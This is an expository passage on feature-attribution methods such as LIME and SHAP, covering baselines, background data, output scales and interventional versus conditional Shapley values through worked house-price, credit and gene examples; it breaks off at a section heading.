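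For images, LIME divides the picture into patches called superpixels. By default, it fills a switched-off patch with the patch's own average colour, though the user can choose a fixed colour such as black (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021, *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*). With every patch off, the picture is a coarse mosaic of itself or a solid black rectangle. LIME switches each patch off with probability one half and makes 1,000 altered images by default, so with about 100 patches, almost certainly none of the images has every patch off, and the intercept is again an extrapolation.

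### Why LIME's sum can miss the output

Consider a model that outputs 1 if a certain shape is fully visible in an image and 0 otherwise. Suppose that the shape covers two patches and that switching off either one hides it. Of the four combinations of these two switches, three give 0 and one gives 1. With a very large bandwidth, LIME gives the four combinations equal weight, and the best-fitting surrogate predicts −1/4 with both patches off, 1/4 with one on, and 3/4 with both on. The explanation is

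$$\tfrac{3}{4} = -\tfrac{1}{4} + \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{1}{2}$$

although the model's output is 1. The constant is negative, and this model can't produce a negative output for any image. With the shape spread over four patches, the same calculation gives an intercept of −0.19, four contributions of 0.125 and a sum of 0.31. Garreau and Mardaoui derived the general rule for the contributions, $1/2^{p-1}$ for each of $p$ patches, and confirmed it on an image of a handwritten digit, with black as the colour of switched-off patches.

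This happens because LIME fits the surrogate to all the altered copies together, and the original is only one point among them. A surrogate with one number per patch can't exactly fit four points that don't lie on a plane, so the error is spread over all of them. LIME gives more weight to copies near the original, which reduces the error there but doesn't remove it. The penalty on large coefficients also shifts the sum, but Garreau and Mardaoui argue that this effect is small enough to ignore with the default settings for images.

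With tabular data, the bins cause a further error even when the model is linear, and more samples don't help. Garreau and von Luxburg ran LIME 100 times on their model $10x_1 - 10x_2$, and the gap between the surrogate's prediction and the model's output clustered around a nonzero value, as their formula implies. They suggest using the size of this gap as a hint about how far to trust the explanation. The gap is easy to calculate from the sum and the model's output.

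KernelSHAP leaves no such gap, because it forces its surrogate to match both the base value and the model's output. Lundberg and Lee note that the software can enforce both constraints by eliminating two unknowns before the fit. It sets the constant to the base value, writes one contribution as the model's output minus the constant and the other contributions, and fits the rest by regression. For the shape detector with a blank image as background, this gives 1 = 0 + 1/2 + 1/2. The contributions happen to equal LIME's, so the two explanations differ here only in the constant. KernelSHAP's exact total doesn't show that a linear surrogate fits well when only some patches are on. With one patch on, the surrogate predicts 1/2, but the model outputs 0.

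### How the constant decides the signs

The predicted price of the house is 100 + 200 − 30 with the raw intercept and 200 + 40 + 30 with the base value. Age contributes −30 in the first sum and +30 in the second, for the same model and house. The −30 is relative to a new house, and the +30 is relative to a house of average age.

For a linear model, the contribution of feature $j$ against a reference value $r_j$ is $\beta_j (x_j - r_j)$. Changing $r_j$ shifts the contribution and the constant by equal amounts in opposite directions, and the contribution changes sign when $r_j$ passes $x_j$. Age therefore makes a negative contribution for this ten-year-old house if the reference age is below ten, and a positive one if it is above ten. If the background consists only of ten-year-old houses that average 80 square metres, the explanation is 230 + 40 + 0, where 230 is the constant, 40 comes from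 size and 0 comes from age.

*TrustyAI Explainability Toolkit* (2021) demonstrates the effect with a model that just adds up its four inputs. For the input (1, 2, 3, 4) and a background of zeros, the contributions are 1, 2, 3 and 4. The paper then replaces the background with 100 points drawn evenly between 0 and 10 and gets drastically different values. Since each feature now averages about 5, the explanation should be close to

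$$10 = 20 - 4 - 3 - 2 - 1$$

Every sign has flipped and the ranking by size has reversed, so the fourth feature's contribution is now the smallest instead of the largest. The zeros look like the natural choice only to someone who knows that the model is a sum, and the paper points out that users of a real model rarely have such knowledge.

Both explanations are correct, but a reader who sees only the contributions may draw opposite conclusions from them. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) shows this for a model that scores the risk of rejection. With the training set as background, one feature contributes negatively, so it seems to protect against rejection. Suppose the feature is debt and the applicant owes 5 thousand, while the average debt is 8 thousand among all applicants and 2 thousand among accepted ones. In a linear model where debt raises the score, this applicant's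 debt lowers the score relative to all applicants but raises it relative to accepted ones. A rejected applicant probably cares more about the comparison with accepted applicants.

### Constants that move between terms

The model's predictions don't determine the split between the constant and the features, because adding 10 to one shape function and subtracting 10 from the constant leaves every prediction unchanged. Any categorical feature has a similar ambiguity.

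Suppose the house model had a term for heating, with electric heating worth 10 thousand less than gas and a heat pump worth 20 thousand more. A regression needs a reference category, whose term is zero. If gas is the reference, the intercept is 100 and gas contributes 0. If electric heating is the reference, the intercept is 90 and gas contributes +10. If the heat pump is the reference, the intercept is 120 and gas contributes −20. The contribution of gas heating therefore depends on the choice of reference category, which many programs make alphabetically.

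*Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (Chen, Covert and colleagues, 2022) uses a linear model that predicts an outcome from height, weight and gender, and explains its prediction for a man using an all-zeros baseline. If the data code men as 0, gender contributes nothing, which suggests that being male makes no difference, but if they code men as 1, gender contributes −10, even though the two models give identical predictions for everyone. With the average as baseline, the coding no longer matters, because swapping 0 and 1 reverses the signs of both the coefficient and the difference from the average, leaving their product unchanged.

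To make the split unique, an analyst has to impose a constraint on each term. There are two common ones:

- Each term is zero at a reference value. The constant is then the output for the input that has all the reference values.
- Each term averages zero over a stated dataset. The constant is then the average prediction over that dataset.

In the heating example, suppose half the houses have gas, 30% have electric heating and 20% have a heat pump. With gas at zero, the heating term averages 0.3 × (−10) + 0.2 × 20 = 1. Centring the term subtracts 1 from each category and adds 1 to the constant, so gas becomes −1, electric heating −11 and the heat pump +19. These values are the same whichever category the regression used as its reference, but they still depend on the dataset, because a town with more heat pumps has a higher average.

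Models with interaction terms need another constraint, because part of an interaction can move into the terms for single features. A product of area and age satisfies

$$\text{area} \cdot \text{age} = (\text{area} - 80)(\text{age} - 20) + 20 \cdot \text{area} + 80 \cdot \text{age} - 1600$$

so an analyst can write it as one interaction, or as a different interaction plus two slopes and a constant. The usual remedy is to require that the interaction term average zero over each of its features while the other stays fixed, which (for independent features) leaves only the version with the centred product.

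One can also mistakenly combine the constant from one split with the contributions from another. Lundberg and Lee's corollary on linear models pairs the raw intercept with the centred contributions. For the house, that gives 100 + 40 + 30 = 170, which is 100 short of the predicted price. Centred contributions should be added to the average prediction, 200.

### Log-odds and probabilities

A classifier's explanation may divide up either the predicted probability $p$ or the logit. With two classes, the logit is the log-odds, $\log(p/(1-p))$, so a logit of 0 corresponds to a probability of 0.5. The conversion between the two scales is nonlinear, so converting the average logit to a probability doesn't generally give the average probability.

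If a background consists of two inputs with logits of −4 and +2, the base value on the logit scale is their average, −1. The corresponding probabilities are 0.02 and 0.88, so the base value on the probability scale is 0.45. Both base values are correct, but a reader who converts −1 to a probability gets 0.27, which is 18 percentage points below the average probability.

The scale can even decide the sign of a contribution. Suppose the model has a single feature and a third input has a logit of −0.5, or a probability of 0.38. Against the same background, the two explanations are

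$$-0.5 = -1 + 0.5 \qquad\text{and}\qquad 0.38 = 0.45 - 0.07$$

The feature raises the output relative to the average logit and lowers it relative to the average probability.

Contributions in log-odds can't be converted to probabilities one at a time either. A contribution of +2 always multiplies the odds by about 7.4, but its effect on the probability depends on the terms before it. If those add up to −1, the contribution raises the probability from 0.27 to 0.73. If they add up to −4, it raises the probability only from 0.02 to 0.12. A reader who wants probabilities should convert the complete sum or have the method explain the probability directly. The first item on Sarpong and Commey's checklist for reporting attributions includes stating which of these outputs the explanation divides.

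### Rebalanced training classes

When one class is rare, developers often train a classifier on a dataset in which both classes are equally common. This changes the constant in a predictable way. By Bayes' rule,

$$\log\frac{P(1 \mid x)}{P(0 \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x \mid 1)}{p(x \mid 0)} + \log\frac{P(1)}{P(0)}$$

The first term on the right measures how much more typical the features $x$ are of the positive class than of the negative class. This term stays the same if the developer selects cases at random within each class. The last term is the log-odds of the positive class in the training data. If 2% of borrowers default, it is log(0.02/0.98) ≈ −3.9, but in a training set rebalanced to 50% defaulters, it is 0. Rebalancing therefore adds about 3.9 to every log-odds that an accurate model learns.

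In a logistic regression of the right form, the whole shift goes into the intercept and the coefficients stay the same apart from sampling noise. The predicted odds are 49 times too high for every borrower, so a borrower whose risk is really 10% gets a predicted risk of 84%. Subtracting 3.9 from the intercept corrects this.

The Shapley base value can move further, because the rebalanced training set often serves as the background data too. Defaulters then make up half of the background instead of 2%, and they have higher logits than other borrowers. If the average difference is 2, this raises the base value by another 0.48 × 2 = 0.96, and the contributions for any one borrower add up to 0.96 less than before. If the background keeps the original mix of borrowers, only the constant changes on the log-odds scale. On the probability scale, the contributions change too, because adding 3.9 to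 the logits changes high and low probabilities by different amounts.

### Three misreadings

The constant is an average of predictions, though readers may take it for the true frequency of the outcome. In a logistic regression fitted with an intercept and no penalty, the average predicted probability over the training data equals the share of positives there. For the constant to match the population frequency, the training data must also have the same share of positives as the population, and the explanation must use probabilities and a representative background. A base value from a model trained on rebalanced data fails the first condition, and one in log-odds fails the second. Even when every condition holds, the constant may differ from the frequency in next year's data if the population changes.

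The constant need not be the output for a neutral input, one that carries no information, though it is also commonly read that way. The regression intercept is the prediction for a house with no floor, and the base value need not match the output for any input. In the parcel example of the previous section it was 1.5, although no customer pays 1.5. Chen and colleagues make a similar point about gender, whose average is a person who is half female and half male, and they doubt that a neutral baseline always exists. In images, a patch that already matches the baseline can't receive any credit, so a black baseline hides the importance of black regions and an average-coloured baseline favours regions that differ from the average.

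The difficulty is greater for text, because any replacement word has its own meaning. Lu (2025), in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations*, explains why a sentiment classifier labelled the review "plot is fun but confusing" as negative. The classifier gives one altered text, "practice is fun but brief", a 0.51 probability of being negative. Restoring the original word "plot" lowers this to 0.03, so the comparison counts heavily against "plot" as a reason for the negative label. Yet "plot" is the second most important reason for that label in the ranking that Lu treats as faithful to the model. Lu proposes choosing replacements that keep each label's probability the same as it would be without the word. That is a reasonable definition of neutral for one word at a time, but this example is limited evidence for it, because the reference ranking is itself only the highest-scoring of the rankings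 that researchers suggested. The drop from 0.51 to 0.03 does correctly measure the effect of using "plot" instead of "practice" in the altered text.

A third misreading is that the constant measures the model's prejudice, because the constant in a neural network is usually called the "bias". Merrick and Taly describe a hiring model that recommends every man and no woman. If the background is their example population, in which 90% of applicants are men, the explanation for a man is 1 = 0.9 + 0.1, with 0.1 for being male. If the background contains equal numbers of men and women, it is 1 = 0.5 + 0.5, and if it contains only women, 1 = 0 + 1. The model discriminates equally in all three cases. The constant equals the share of men in the background, and the contribution of gender looks small in the first case because most of the people in the comparison are also men. Changing the applicant's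 gender in the input reveals the problem, since the output goes from 1 to 0. Comparing constants can still help, because if one explanation uses women as the background and another uses men, the difference between their constants is the gap in average output between the groups. That gap alone doesn't show whether the model uses gender or something else that differs between the groups.

### How much the background data matter

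Most users take a random sample of the training data as the background instead of choosing one for a particular comparison. *An empirical study of the effect of background data size* (2022) notes that the SHAP software's documentation suggests 100 cases, while published studies use various other numbers. In a pilot experiment with small random backgrounds, the SHAP values of single inputs and the overall ranking of the variables fluctuated from one sample to the next.

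In the house model, if ages run evenly from 0 to 40 years, the average age in a random sample of ten houses typically misses the true average by 3.7 years, which shifts every age contribution by 11 thousand. An 18-year-old house should have an age contribution of +6 thousand, so its sign depends largely on which ten houses are sampled. With 100 houses, the typical error in the age contributions falls to 3.5 thousand. The typical error in the constant falls from 18 thousand to 6 thousand if area and age are independent. Chen and colleagues recommend random selection when the background is large. For small backgrounds, they suggest clustering the data first so that the few cases cover the whole range.

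*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) describes the same variation differently. A finite background defines its own distribution, and the Shapley values for that distribution are exact. Two runs with different backgrounds can therefore disagree even if neither contains a calculation error. A user interested in the whole population should still treat the disagreement as sampling error and use a larger background.

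*RelShap* (2026) argues that it hardly matters whether the background comes from the training data or the full dataset, as long as both have the same distribution. The paper makes this argument to defend its own set-up and does not base it on an experiment, but large enough samples from the same distribution do have nearly the same averages. *RelShap* also cites earlier work in which a skewed or deliberately manipulated background substantially distorted the explanations. An organisation that wants a sensitive feature to look harmless could therefore pick a background in which most cases share the explained person's value, as in the hiring example with 90% men.

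A large background can conceal comparisons that point in opposite directions, because the Shapley values are averages over comparisons with single background examples. For example, the age of the ten-year-old house contributes −30 when compared with a new house and +90 when compared with a 40-year-old house, but the explanation shows only the average, +30. Merrick and Taly use the separate comparisons to calculate how uncertain the average is. Plotting them would also show whether the background mixes groups that a reader would rather keep separate.

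### Choosing a comparison

A good background or baseline completes the question "why this output rather than …?" in the way the reader intends. An estate agent who wants to know why an estimate exceeds the typical one needs a random sample of the houses the model will value. If the agent means the typical ten-year-old house, the sample should contain only ten-year-old houses, and age will rightly get zero attribution. In a medical example from Chen and colleagues, the background is older men, so the attributions explain why one older man's predicted risk of death differs from that of older men in general. A rejected applicant may want a comparison with accepted applicants.

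A single baseline suits a comparison with one specific alternative, such as the same house before a renovation or last month's credit file. Without such an alternative, the baseline is a convention, so it helps to try several and see which contributions keep their signs. Sampling each feature uniformly from its whole range removes the influence of common values, but Merrick and Taly warn that it can fill the background with unrealistic inputs whose outputs outweigh those of the relevant inputs.

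Before reading any contribution, the user can check the choice of baseline by asking whether 200 thousand is a sensible price for the houses in the comparison, or whether a base value of 0 in log-odds, a probability of 0.5, is plausible for an outcome that occurs in 2% of cases. An explanation written for others should state either the baseline or the source and size of the background data, along with the output scale and any rebalancing of the classes. With that information, a reader can interpret +30 for age as meaning that this house is ten years younger than the average house in last year's sales, and that the model adds 30 thousand to the predicted price for that difference.

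## Correlated features and the two ways of leaving a feature out

Two analysts can explain the same prediction with the same background data and still get different Shapley values. Suppose area is present and age is absent. One analyst averages the model's output over the ages of all the background houses, while the other uses only the ages of houses with this area. If larger houses tend to be newer, the two averages differ, and the contributions may differ too.

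### Two value functions

Averaging over all the background houses gives the interventional value function, as in the earlier examples,

$$v_{\text{int}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

and averaging over the matching houses gives the conditional one,

$$v_{\text{cond}}(S) = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S}) \,\big|\, X_S = x_S\big]$$

Only the distribution of the absent features differs. Many papers call the interventional version "marginal" and the conditional version "observational".

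With no feature present, both functions equal the average output, and with every feature present, both equal $f(x)$. The two versions therefore have the same base value and the same total, and can differ only in how they divide that total among the features. If the features are mutually independent, the present features carry no information about the absent ones, so the two versions agree, as Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) prove in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*. Sarpong and Commey slightly overstate the difference when they write that the Shapley values differ in all other cases, since correlated features can get the same contributions from both versions by coincidence.

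For the house model, $100 + 2 \cdot \text{area} - 3 \cdot \text{age}$, suppose now that older houses tend to be smaller. Area and age are jointly normal with averages of 80 and 20, standard deviations of 20 and 10, and a correlation of −0.5. The expected age of a house then falls by a quarter of a year for each extra square metre, and the expected area falls by one square metre for each extra year. Houses of 100 square metres are 15 years old on average, and ten-year-old houses average 90 square metres. Since the model is linear, its expected output is its output for these expected values:

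| Present features | Interventional | Conditional |
|---|---|---|
| none | 200 | 200 |
| area = 100 | 240 | 255 |
| age = 10 | 230 | 250 |
| both | 270 | 270 |

The interventional contributions are 40 and 30, as before. In the conditional column, area adds 55 if it comes first and 20 if it comes second, an average of 37.5. Age adds 50 or 15, an average of 32.5.

The shift occurs because each feature carries information about the other. Learning the area raises the expected price by 40 directly and by another 15 because a large house is probably newer. Learning the age raises it by 30 directly and by another 20 because a newer house is probably larger. A feature's attribution includes this indirect amount only when the feature comes first, which happens in half of the orders, and the other feature's attribution is then lower by the same amount. The average attribution for area is therefore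 40 + 7.5 − 10 = 37.5.

The disagreement is sharper for a model that ignores age, such as $40 + 2 \cdot \text{area}$. Its output for this house is 240, and its average output is again 200. The interventional explanation is 240 = 200 + 40 + 0. Under the conditional version, learning that the house is ten years old raises the expected area to 90 and the expected output to 220. Age adds 20 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so the explanation is

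$$240 = 200 + 30 + 10$$

with 10 for a feature that doesn't appear in the formula.

This does not violate the dummy axiom, which gives zero to a feature that adds nothing to any set, because the axiom concerns the value function and age adds 20 to the empty set. Sundararajan and Najmi use the name Dummy for a different requirement, that a feature must get zero if changing it never changes the model's output. Interventional values always meet that requirement, but conditional values may not.

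### Interventions on a model's inputs

Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP with the conditional value function in 2017 but approximated it with the interventional one, which is far easier to compute. Other researchers then tried to improve the approximation. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* that these efforts were mistaken because the interventional function was the right one to use in the first place.

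Their argument starts from Pearl's distinction between observing and setting a variable. If several inputs have a common cause, observing a high value of one makes high or low values of the others more likely. Setting that input by hand leaves the others at their usual joint distribution. An explanation is supposed to isolate the effect of a feature's value on the output, so it needs to use this usual joint distribution for the other inputs.

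An obvious objection is that nobody can set a house's age, and that enlarging a house may change other things about it. Janzing and colleagues answer by drawing two nodes for each feature. One stands for the real quantity, such as the floor area of the building, and the other for the number entered into the model. The real quantities may influence one another in any way. Each has an arrow to its own input, and the inputs have arrows to the model's output but not to one another. In ordinary use the input equals the real quantity. An intervention cuts the arrow between them and sets the input to a chosen number, while the remaining inputs still record the real quantities. In this graph,

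$$E[Y \mid do(X_S = x_S)] = E\big[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\big]$$

and the right-hand side is the interventional value function. Filling in the absent features from the background data is therefore a real intervention, carried out on the model.

The resulting causal claim is narrow. If someone takes records at random from the background data, overwrites the area field with 100 and leaves the age field alone, the average estimate will rise from 200 to 240. An interventional Shapley value averages such effects over the different sets of fields that someone might already have overwritten. $Y$ is always the program's output, which Janzing and colleagues explicitly distinguish from a property of the external world. They add that the attribute being predicted may even cause the features, as a disease causes its symptoms. So we can't infer from the +40 for area what this house, or any house, would sell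 for after an extension.

You can make the argument without knowing how area, age and price are related, because it isn't about those relations. The interventional version leaves out any effect that one feature has through another, as *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) notes in proposing Shapley values that do use a causal graph.

Janzing and colleagues also ran numerical tests on correlated normal data, using random linear models in which some coefficients were zero. They ran others on smartphone sensor readings, fitting linear models that used three randomly chosen features to predict a fourth. In each of 1,000 runs, they compared both kinds of Shapley value with the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average. The interventional values came much closer. For a linear model, however, this product is the interventional value. The tests therefore measure how far conditional values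 depart from it and don't show that it is the right target.

### Many Shapley values

The theorem that singles out the Shapley value applies only once someone has chosen a value function, and it doesn't say which one to choose. Sundararajan and Najmi catalogue the choices in use, including these:

- Conditional expectations Shapley averages over cases that match the explained input on the present features.
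- Baseline Shapley takes the absent features from one chosen baseline.
- Random baseline Shapley averages the results of Baseline Shapley over baselines drawn from the data, which gives the interventional values.
- A further version draws each absent feature separately, which also breaks the correlations among the absent features.

Drawing each feature separately can even change the constant. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are either both 0 or both 1, with equal probability, the average of $x_1 x_2$ is 0.5, but drawing them separately lowers it to 0.25.

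Sundararajan and Najmi are most critical of the conditional version when it uses the training data directly. With continuous features, usually no other case has exactly the same value. If no other house has an area of exactly 100 or an age of exactly 10, either feature alone identifies the house. Whichever comes first gets the whole 70 thousand, so each averages 35 thousand. For the model that ignores age, each feature would get 20 thousand. They confirmed the problem on records of 442 diabetes patients. Their linear model used three of ten features, but the conditional method also gave credit to the other seven. After they added a tiny amount of noise to the data, all ten features got identical contributions. Counting nearby cases as matches helps, but the contributions then depend on how near a match must be.

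The sign of a conditional contribution can also mislead when the data contain exact matches. Sundararajan and Najmi use the model $100x + y$ and three equally common cases, (1, 1), (1, 0) and (0, 1). For the input (1, 0), the contribution of $y$ is +16.1. Raising $y$ to 1 raises the output from 100 to 101, but the contribution of $y$ falls to −7.9. In these data $y = 0$ occurs only with $x = 1$, so learning that $y$ is 0 reveals that the output is high. A reader who relied on these signs to understand the model would wrongly conclude that raising $y$ lowers the output.

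They also report that conditional contributions aren't linear, meaning that the contributions for a sum of two models can differ from the sum of the models' contributions. In their example, this happens because they explain each separate model with only the feature it uses and the combined model with both. If all three explanations include both features, the contributions add up, so the underlying problem is that conditional contributions depend on which features are included.

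Kumar and colleagues analyse that sensitivity by adding an exact copy of a feature. In the house example, the copy could be the year of construction, which the model doesn't use. Area's conditional contribution falls from 37.5 to 31.7, while age and year get 19.2 each and together exceed area, although the model and its estimates are unchanged. With interventional values, area and age keep 40 and 30, and year gets zero. Kumar and colleagues point out that two fairness audits of the same model could reach different results because only one auditor included a redundant column.

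### Impossible inputs

One objection to the interventional method is that it can create impossible records. Kumar and colleagues consider a model with a third input that is the product of the other two. Suppose the house data had such a column for area times age, which is 1,000 for this house. When that column is left out, the interventional method copies its value from another house and may enter 2,400 beside an area of 100 and an age of 10. No house has those three values. The training data contained no such record, so nothing in training made the model's output for it sensible, yet the explanation uses that output. The main objection in *shapr* (2025), which describes software for conditional values, is that interventional values for strongly dependent features rest partly on such outputs, which have little practical relevance, and can be misleading.

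Suppose the data hold the area twice, once from the seller and once from the land registry, and the two always agree. The three formulas below then give the same estimate for every real house. For a house of 100 square metres, the contributions of the two columns are:

| Model | Interventional (seller, registry) | Conditional (seller, registry) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 + 2·seller | 40, 0 | 20, 20 |
| 40 + 2·registry | 0, 40 | 20, 20 |
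| 40 + 6·seller − 4·registry | 120, −80 | 20, 20 |

A supporter of conditional values would say that the −80 describes only imaginary houses whose two areas differ. *InstaSHAP* (2025) objects more generally that baseline and interventional methods give too much weight to a model's algebraic form and too little to the statistical structure of the data. But a programmer may want that algebraic information, because the conditional values can't distinguish the three formulas, which respond differently to an error in the registry. If the registry records ten square metres too many, the estimate stays the same under the first formula, rises by 20 under the second and falls by 40 under the third.

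People can also exploit the dependence on unrealistic inputs to deceive deliberately. Kumar and colleagues describe how Slack and colleagues (2020) built models that discriminated by a protected feature on realistic inputs but behaved differently on the artificial inputs that KernelSHAP creates. The explanations made the models look fair, so an auditor who looked only at interventional values would have missed discrimination that affected every real applicant.

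The positive case for conditional values is that a contribution should measure what a feature's value tells us about the output. On this view, the +10 for age in the model that ignores age is correct, because someone who knows only that a house is ten years old should expect a higher estimate. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* gives a real example, a linear model trained on a health survey of 25,535 people to predict death within five years from age, income, blood pressure and waist circumference. The model did not use body mass index, but the conditional explanation still gave it credit because it correlates with the features in the model.

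Such credit could help reveal that a lender's model uses postcodes as a stand-in for ethnicity after the lender has removed ethnicity from its inputs. As Sundararajan and Najmi warn, it could also lead an auditor to accuse a lender whose model doesn't respond to ethnicity at all. A conditional contribution can't distinguish these cases, because it shows only that the feature carries information about the output. *True to the Model or True to the Data?* concedes that an ordinary correlation analysis would also find stand-in variables.

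Conditional values are also much harder to compute, because they require the distribution of the absent features for every possible set of present ones. The true distributions are unknown outside artificial examples, so Chen and colleagues review ways to estimate them. Assuming normal distributions is fast but can be badly wrong. They consider it most promising to train a second network, either to generate plausible values for the absent features or to predict the model's output from incomplete inputs, but the quality of the result is difficult to check. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) uses networks pretrained on many tables for the same task. A surprising conditional contribution may therefore reflect either the data or an error in the estimated distribution.

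### True to the model or true to the data

*True to the Model or True to the Data?* proposes settling the dispute according to what the user wants to learn. It recommends interventional values for understanding a particular model and conditional values for using the model to learn about the data, and it tests both recommendations.

The paper's experiment for the model used a logistic regression trained to predict default from the records of LendingClub, a peer-to-peer lender. Each applicant's features were ranked by Shapley value and then set to their averages one at a time, up to ten features. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the interventional ranking than with the conditional one. This follows almost entirely from the arithmetic, because setting a feature to its average in a logistic regression lowers the log-odds by exactly that feature's interventional value, so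 no other ranking can lower them faster. The experiment does show how much smaller the reduction is when a person chooses features by their conditional values, which give some credit to features whose change has little or no effect on the model's output.

One experiment used the measured activity of 1,000 genes in leukaemia patients and simulated a drug response as the sum of 40 randomly chosen genes plus noise. The genes were then ranked by the average size of their Shapley values for a lasso, a linear regression that sets many coefficients to zero. However many top-ranked genes were counted, the conditional ranking included more of the 40 than the interventional ranking did. A lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the rest, and sometimes it keeps the wrong one. Conditional values give some credit to the dropped genes, which makes them useful for choosing candidates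 to test in the laboratory. But because they spread credit over the whole group, they don't show which gene in it drives the response.

An elastic net, a regression that tends to share weight among correlated features, also recovered more of the true genes than the lasso when its features were ranked by interventional values. Fitting it took seconds, whereas calculating the conditional values took six hours on a laptop. For a scientist with this aim, changing the model may be more practical than changing the explanation.

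Bordt and von Luxburg (2023), in *From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back*, add an argument for the interventional version that does not rely on causal language. If a model is a sum of one curve per feature, interventional values reproduce those curves, up to a constant, however strongly the features depend on one another. Conditional values are guaranteed to do so only if the features are independent. In the house model, a 100-square-metre house has an interventional area contribution of 40 whatever its age. Its conditional area contribution is 37.5 if it is ten years old and 57.5 if it is 30, although the model adds 2 thousand per square metre in both cases. Bordt and von Luxburg also checked this on an additive model trained on census data, and the interventional values from KernelSHAP fell almost exactly on the model's curve.

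The purpose-based proposal is sound within limits. A user who asks which inputs the model responds to needs interventional values, and one who asks what a feature's value indicates about the model's output needs conditional ones. But "true to the data" is a misleading name for the second case, because conditional values still explain the model's output. If the model is wrong about the outcome, they divide its incorrect predictions among the features. Interventional values have a similar limit, since a feature the model uses may have no link to the outcome, as with suppressor variables.

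### Restricting interventions to realistic inputs

Some researchers want to keep the intervention and drop the impossible inputs. Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023), in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values*, propose a method called ManifoldShap, with the value function

$$v(S) = E\big[f(X) \,\big|\, do(X_S = x_S),\; X \in \mathcal{Z}\big]$$

Here $\mathcal{Z}$ is a region of realistic inputs, for instance the densest region that contains 99.9% of the data. The method fills in the absent features from the background, discards the combinations that fall outside $\mathcal{Z}$ and averages the outputs for the rest. A classifier trained to recognise realistic inputs can identify which combinations to discard. If the outputs of two models differ by at most $\varepsilon$ inside $\mathcal{Z}$, their value functions also differ by at most $\varepsilon$, however much the models differ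 outside it.

An earlier proposal multiplied the model's output by the probability density of the input, so that unlikely inputs had little influence. Taufiq and colleagues show that the resulting attributions can explain the wrong function. If $x_1$ and $x_2$ are independent standard normal features and the model is $\exp(x_1^2/2)$, multiplying by the density cancels $x_1$ and leaves a function of $x_2$ alone, so $x_1$ gets zero attribution even though it is the only feature the model uses.

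One experiment tested the methods on two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a model equal to $x_1$, and counted for how many of 500 inputs $x_2$ got the larger contribution. A second version of the model also responded strongly to $x_2$, but only outside the region containing 99.9% of the data.

| Method | Original model | Altered model |
|---|---|---|
| Interventional | 0% | over 50% |
| Conditional | over 30% | more than ManifoldShap |
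| ManifoldShap | 4% | about 10% |

The 4% arises because discarding unrealistic combinations brings back some of the correlation, and with it some credit for unused features. If two columns are almost copies of each other, only combinations in which they nearly agree are left, so ManifoldShap gives nearly the same answer as the conditional version. A larger region brings ManifoldShap closer to the interventional values but also lets in more unrealistic inputs.

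Taufiq and colleagues also repeated Slack and colleagues' deception on records of 6,172 criminal defendants in Florida and on crime data for American communities. Their classifier used only race on realistic inputs, and elsewhere used only two invented columns that they had made correlate with race. In the crime data, race meant the white share of a community's population. Both interventional and conditional values ranked an invented column first more often than race. ManifoldShap ranked race first for most cases and never ranked an invented column first. The test favoured ManifoldShap because the deceptive model switched its behaviour at the edge of the same region that ManifoldShap used. In a real audit, the auditor wouldn't know where the deceiver had drawn that boundary.

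### What software computes

Papers and programs don't always use the same version of Shapley values. *Computing Conditional Shapley Values Using Tabular Foundation Models* calls the conditional formulation standard. But when Chen and colleagues surveyed the algorithms associated with the SHAP package in 2022, most of them estimated interventional values. These included KernelSHAP, the basic method for linear models, DeepSHAP for neural networks and one of two methods for trees. Bordt and von Luxburg also describe the default KernelSHAP of 2023 as an approximation to the interventional version. SHAP also offers a conditional option for linear models, and *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) used its linear explainer to compute both kinds of value. The *shapr* package, for R and Python, is built for conditional values.

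Tree models need particular care because the name TreeSHAP covers both versions. The interventional form uses background data. The path-dependent form weights its averages by the number of training cases that reached each branch, and Chen and colleagues class it as an approximate conditional method. Defaults can change between releases, so an analyst should record the setting and the software version.

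Adding an unused column that correlates with a used one partly tests whether an attribution method is interventional. If the column gets credit beyond sampling noise, the method isn't interventional. A zero is inconclusive. Kumar and colleagues point out that path-dependent TreeSHAP has no information about columns that the trees never use, so it also gives them zero credit.

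## Why a contribution is not an effect in the world

Janzing and colleagues stress that an interventional Shapley value averages the effects of changing the program's inputs, not of changing the house. Buyers may not respond to a larger house the way the program responds to a larger value for size. Nobody knows the true response in real data, so Dillon and colleagues simulated a business in which they specified all the causes themselves.

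### A simulated subscription business

The company in the simulation sells a subscription and wants to predict which of its 10,000 customers will renew. Its data have eight features: the discount offered, advertising spend, monthly usage, time since the last upgrade, bugs reported, sales calls, interactions with the customer, and the state of the regional economy. The data leave out two variables that also affect renewal: how much the customer needs the product, and how many bugs the customer ran into.

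Product need influences many of the other variables. Customers who need the product more use it more and report a larger share of the bugs they find. They also get smaller discounts, because the sales team saves large discounts for customers who seem likely to leave. Advertising spend closely follows monthly usage, with extra spending soon after an upgrade.

A formula in the simulation sets each customer's log-odds of renewal. An increase of one standard deviation in product need adds about 1.26. A discount ten percentage points larger adds 0.035, each bug the customer encounters subtracts 0.0175, and moving from the worst economy to the best adds 0.7. Bug reports don't appear in the formula, and advertising has a weight of zero.

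Dillon and colleagues trained XGBoost, a program that adds up many small decision trees, on the eight features and explained its predictions with SHAP. Discount, advertising spend and bugs reported had the largest contributions on average. To find the true effects, they carried out Pearl's $do(X = x)$ literally by rerunning the simulation with one feature fixed at a chosen value for every customer and recording how many renewed. They repeated this for up to 20 values of each feature.

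| Feature | Change in predicted renewal as the feature rises, according to SHAP | True effect on renewal |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs reported | rises | none |
| Discount | falls | rises slightly |
| Advertising spend | rises | none |
| State of the economy | rises | rises by about as much |
| Sales calls | rises | rises by more |

The model is still useful for forecasting revenue, because customers who report more bugs renew more often. But a manager who uses the SHAP plots to decide what to change could be misled. Cutting discounts would lose a few customers, and extra advertising would have no effect.

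### Hidden confounding

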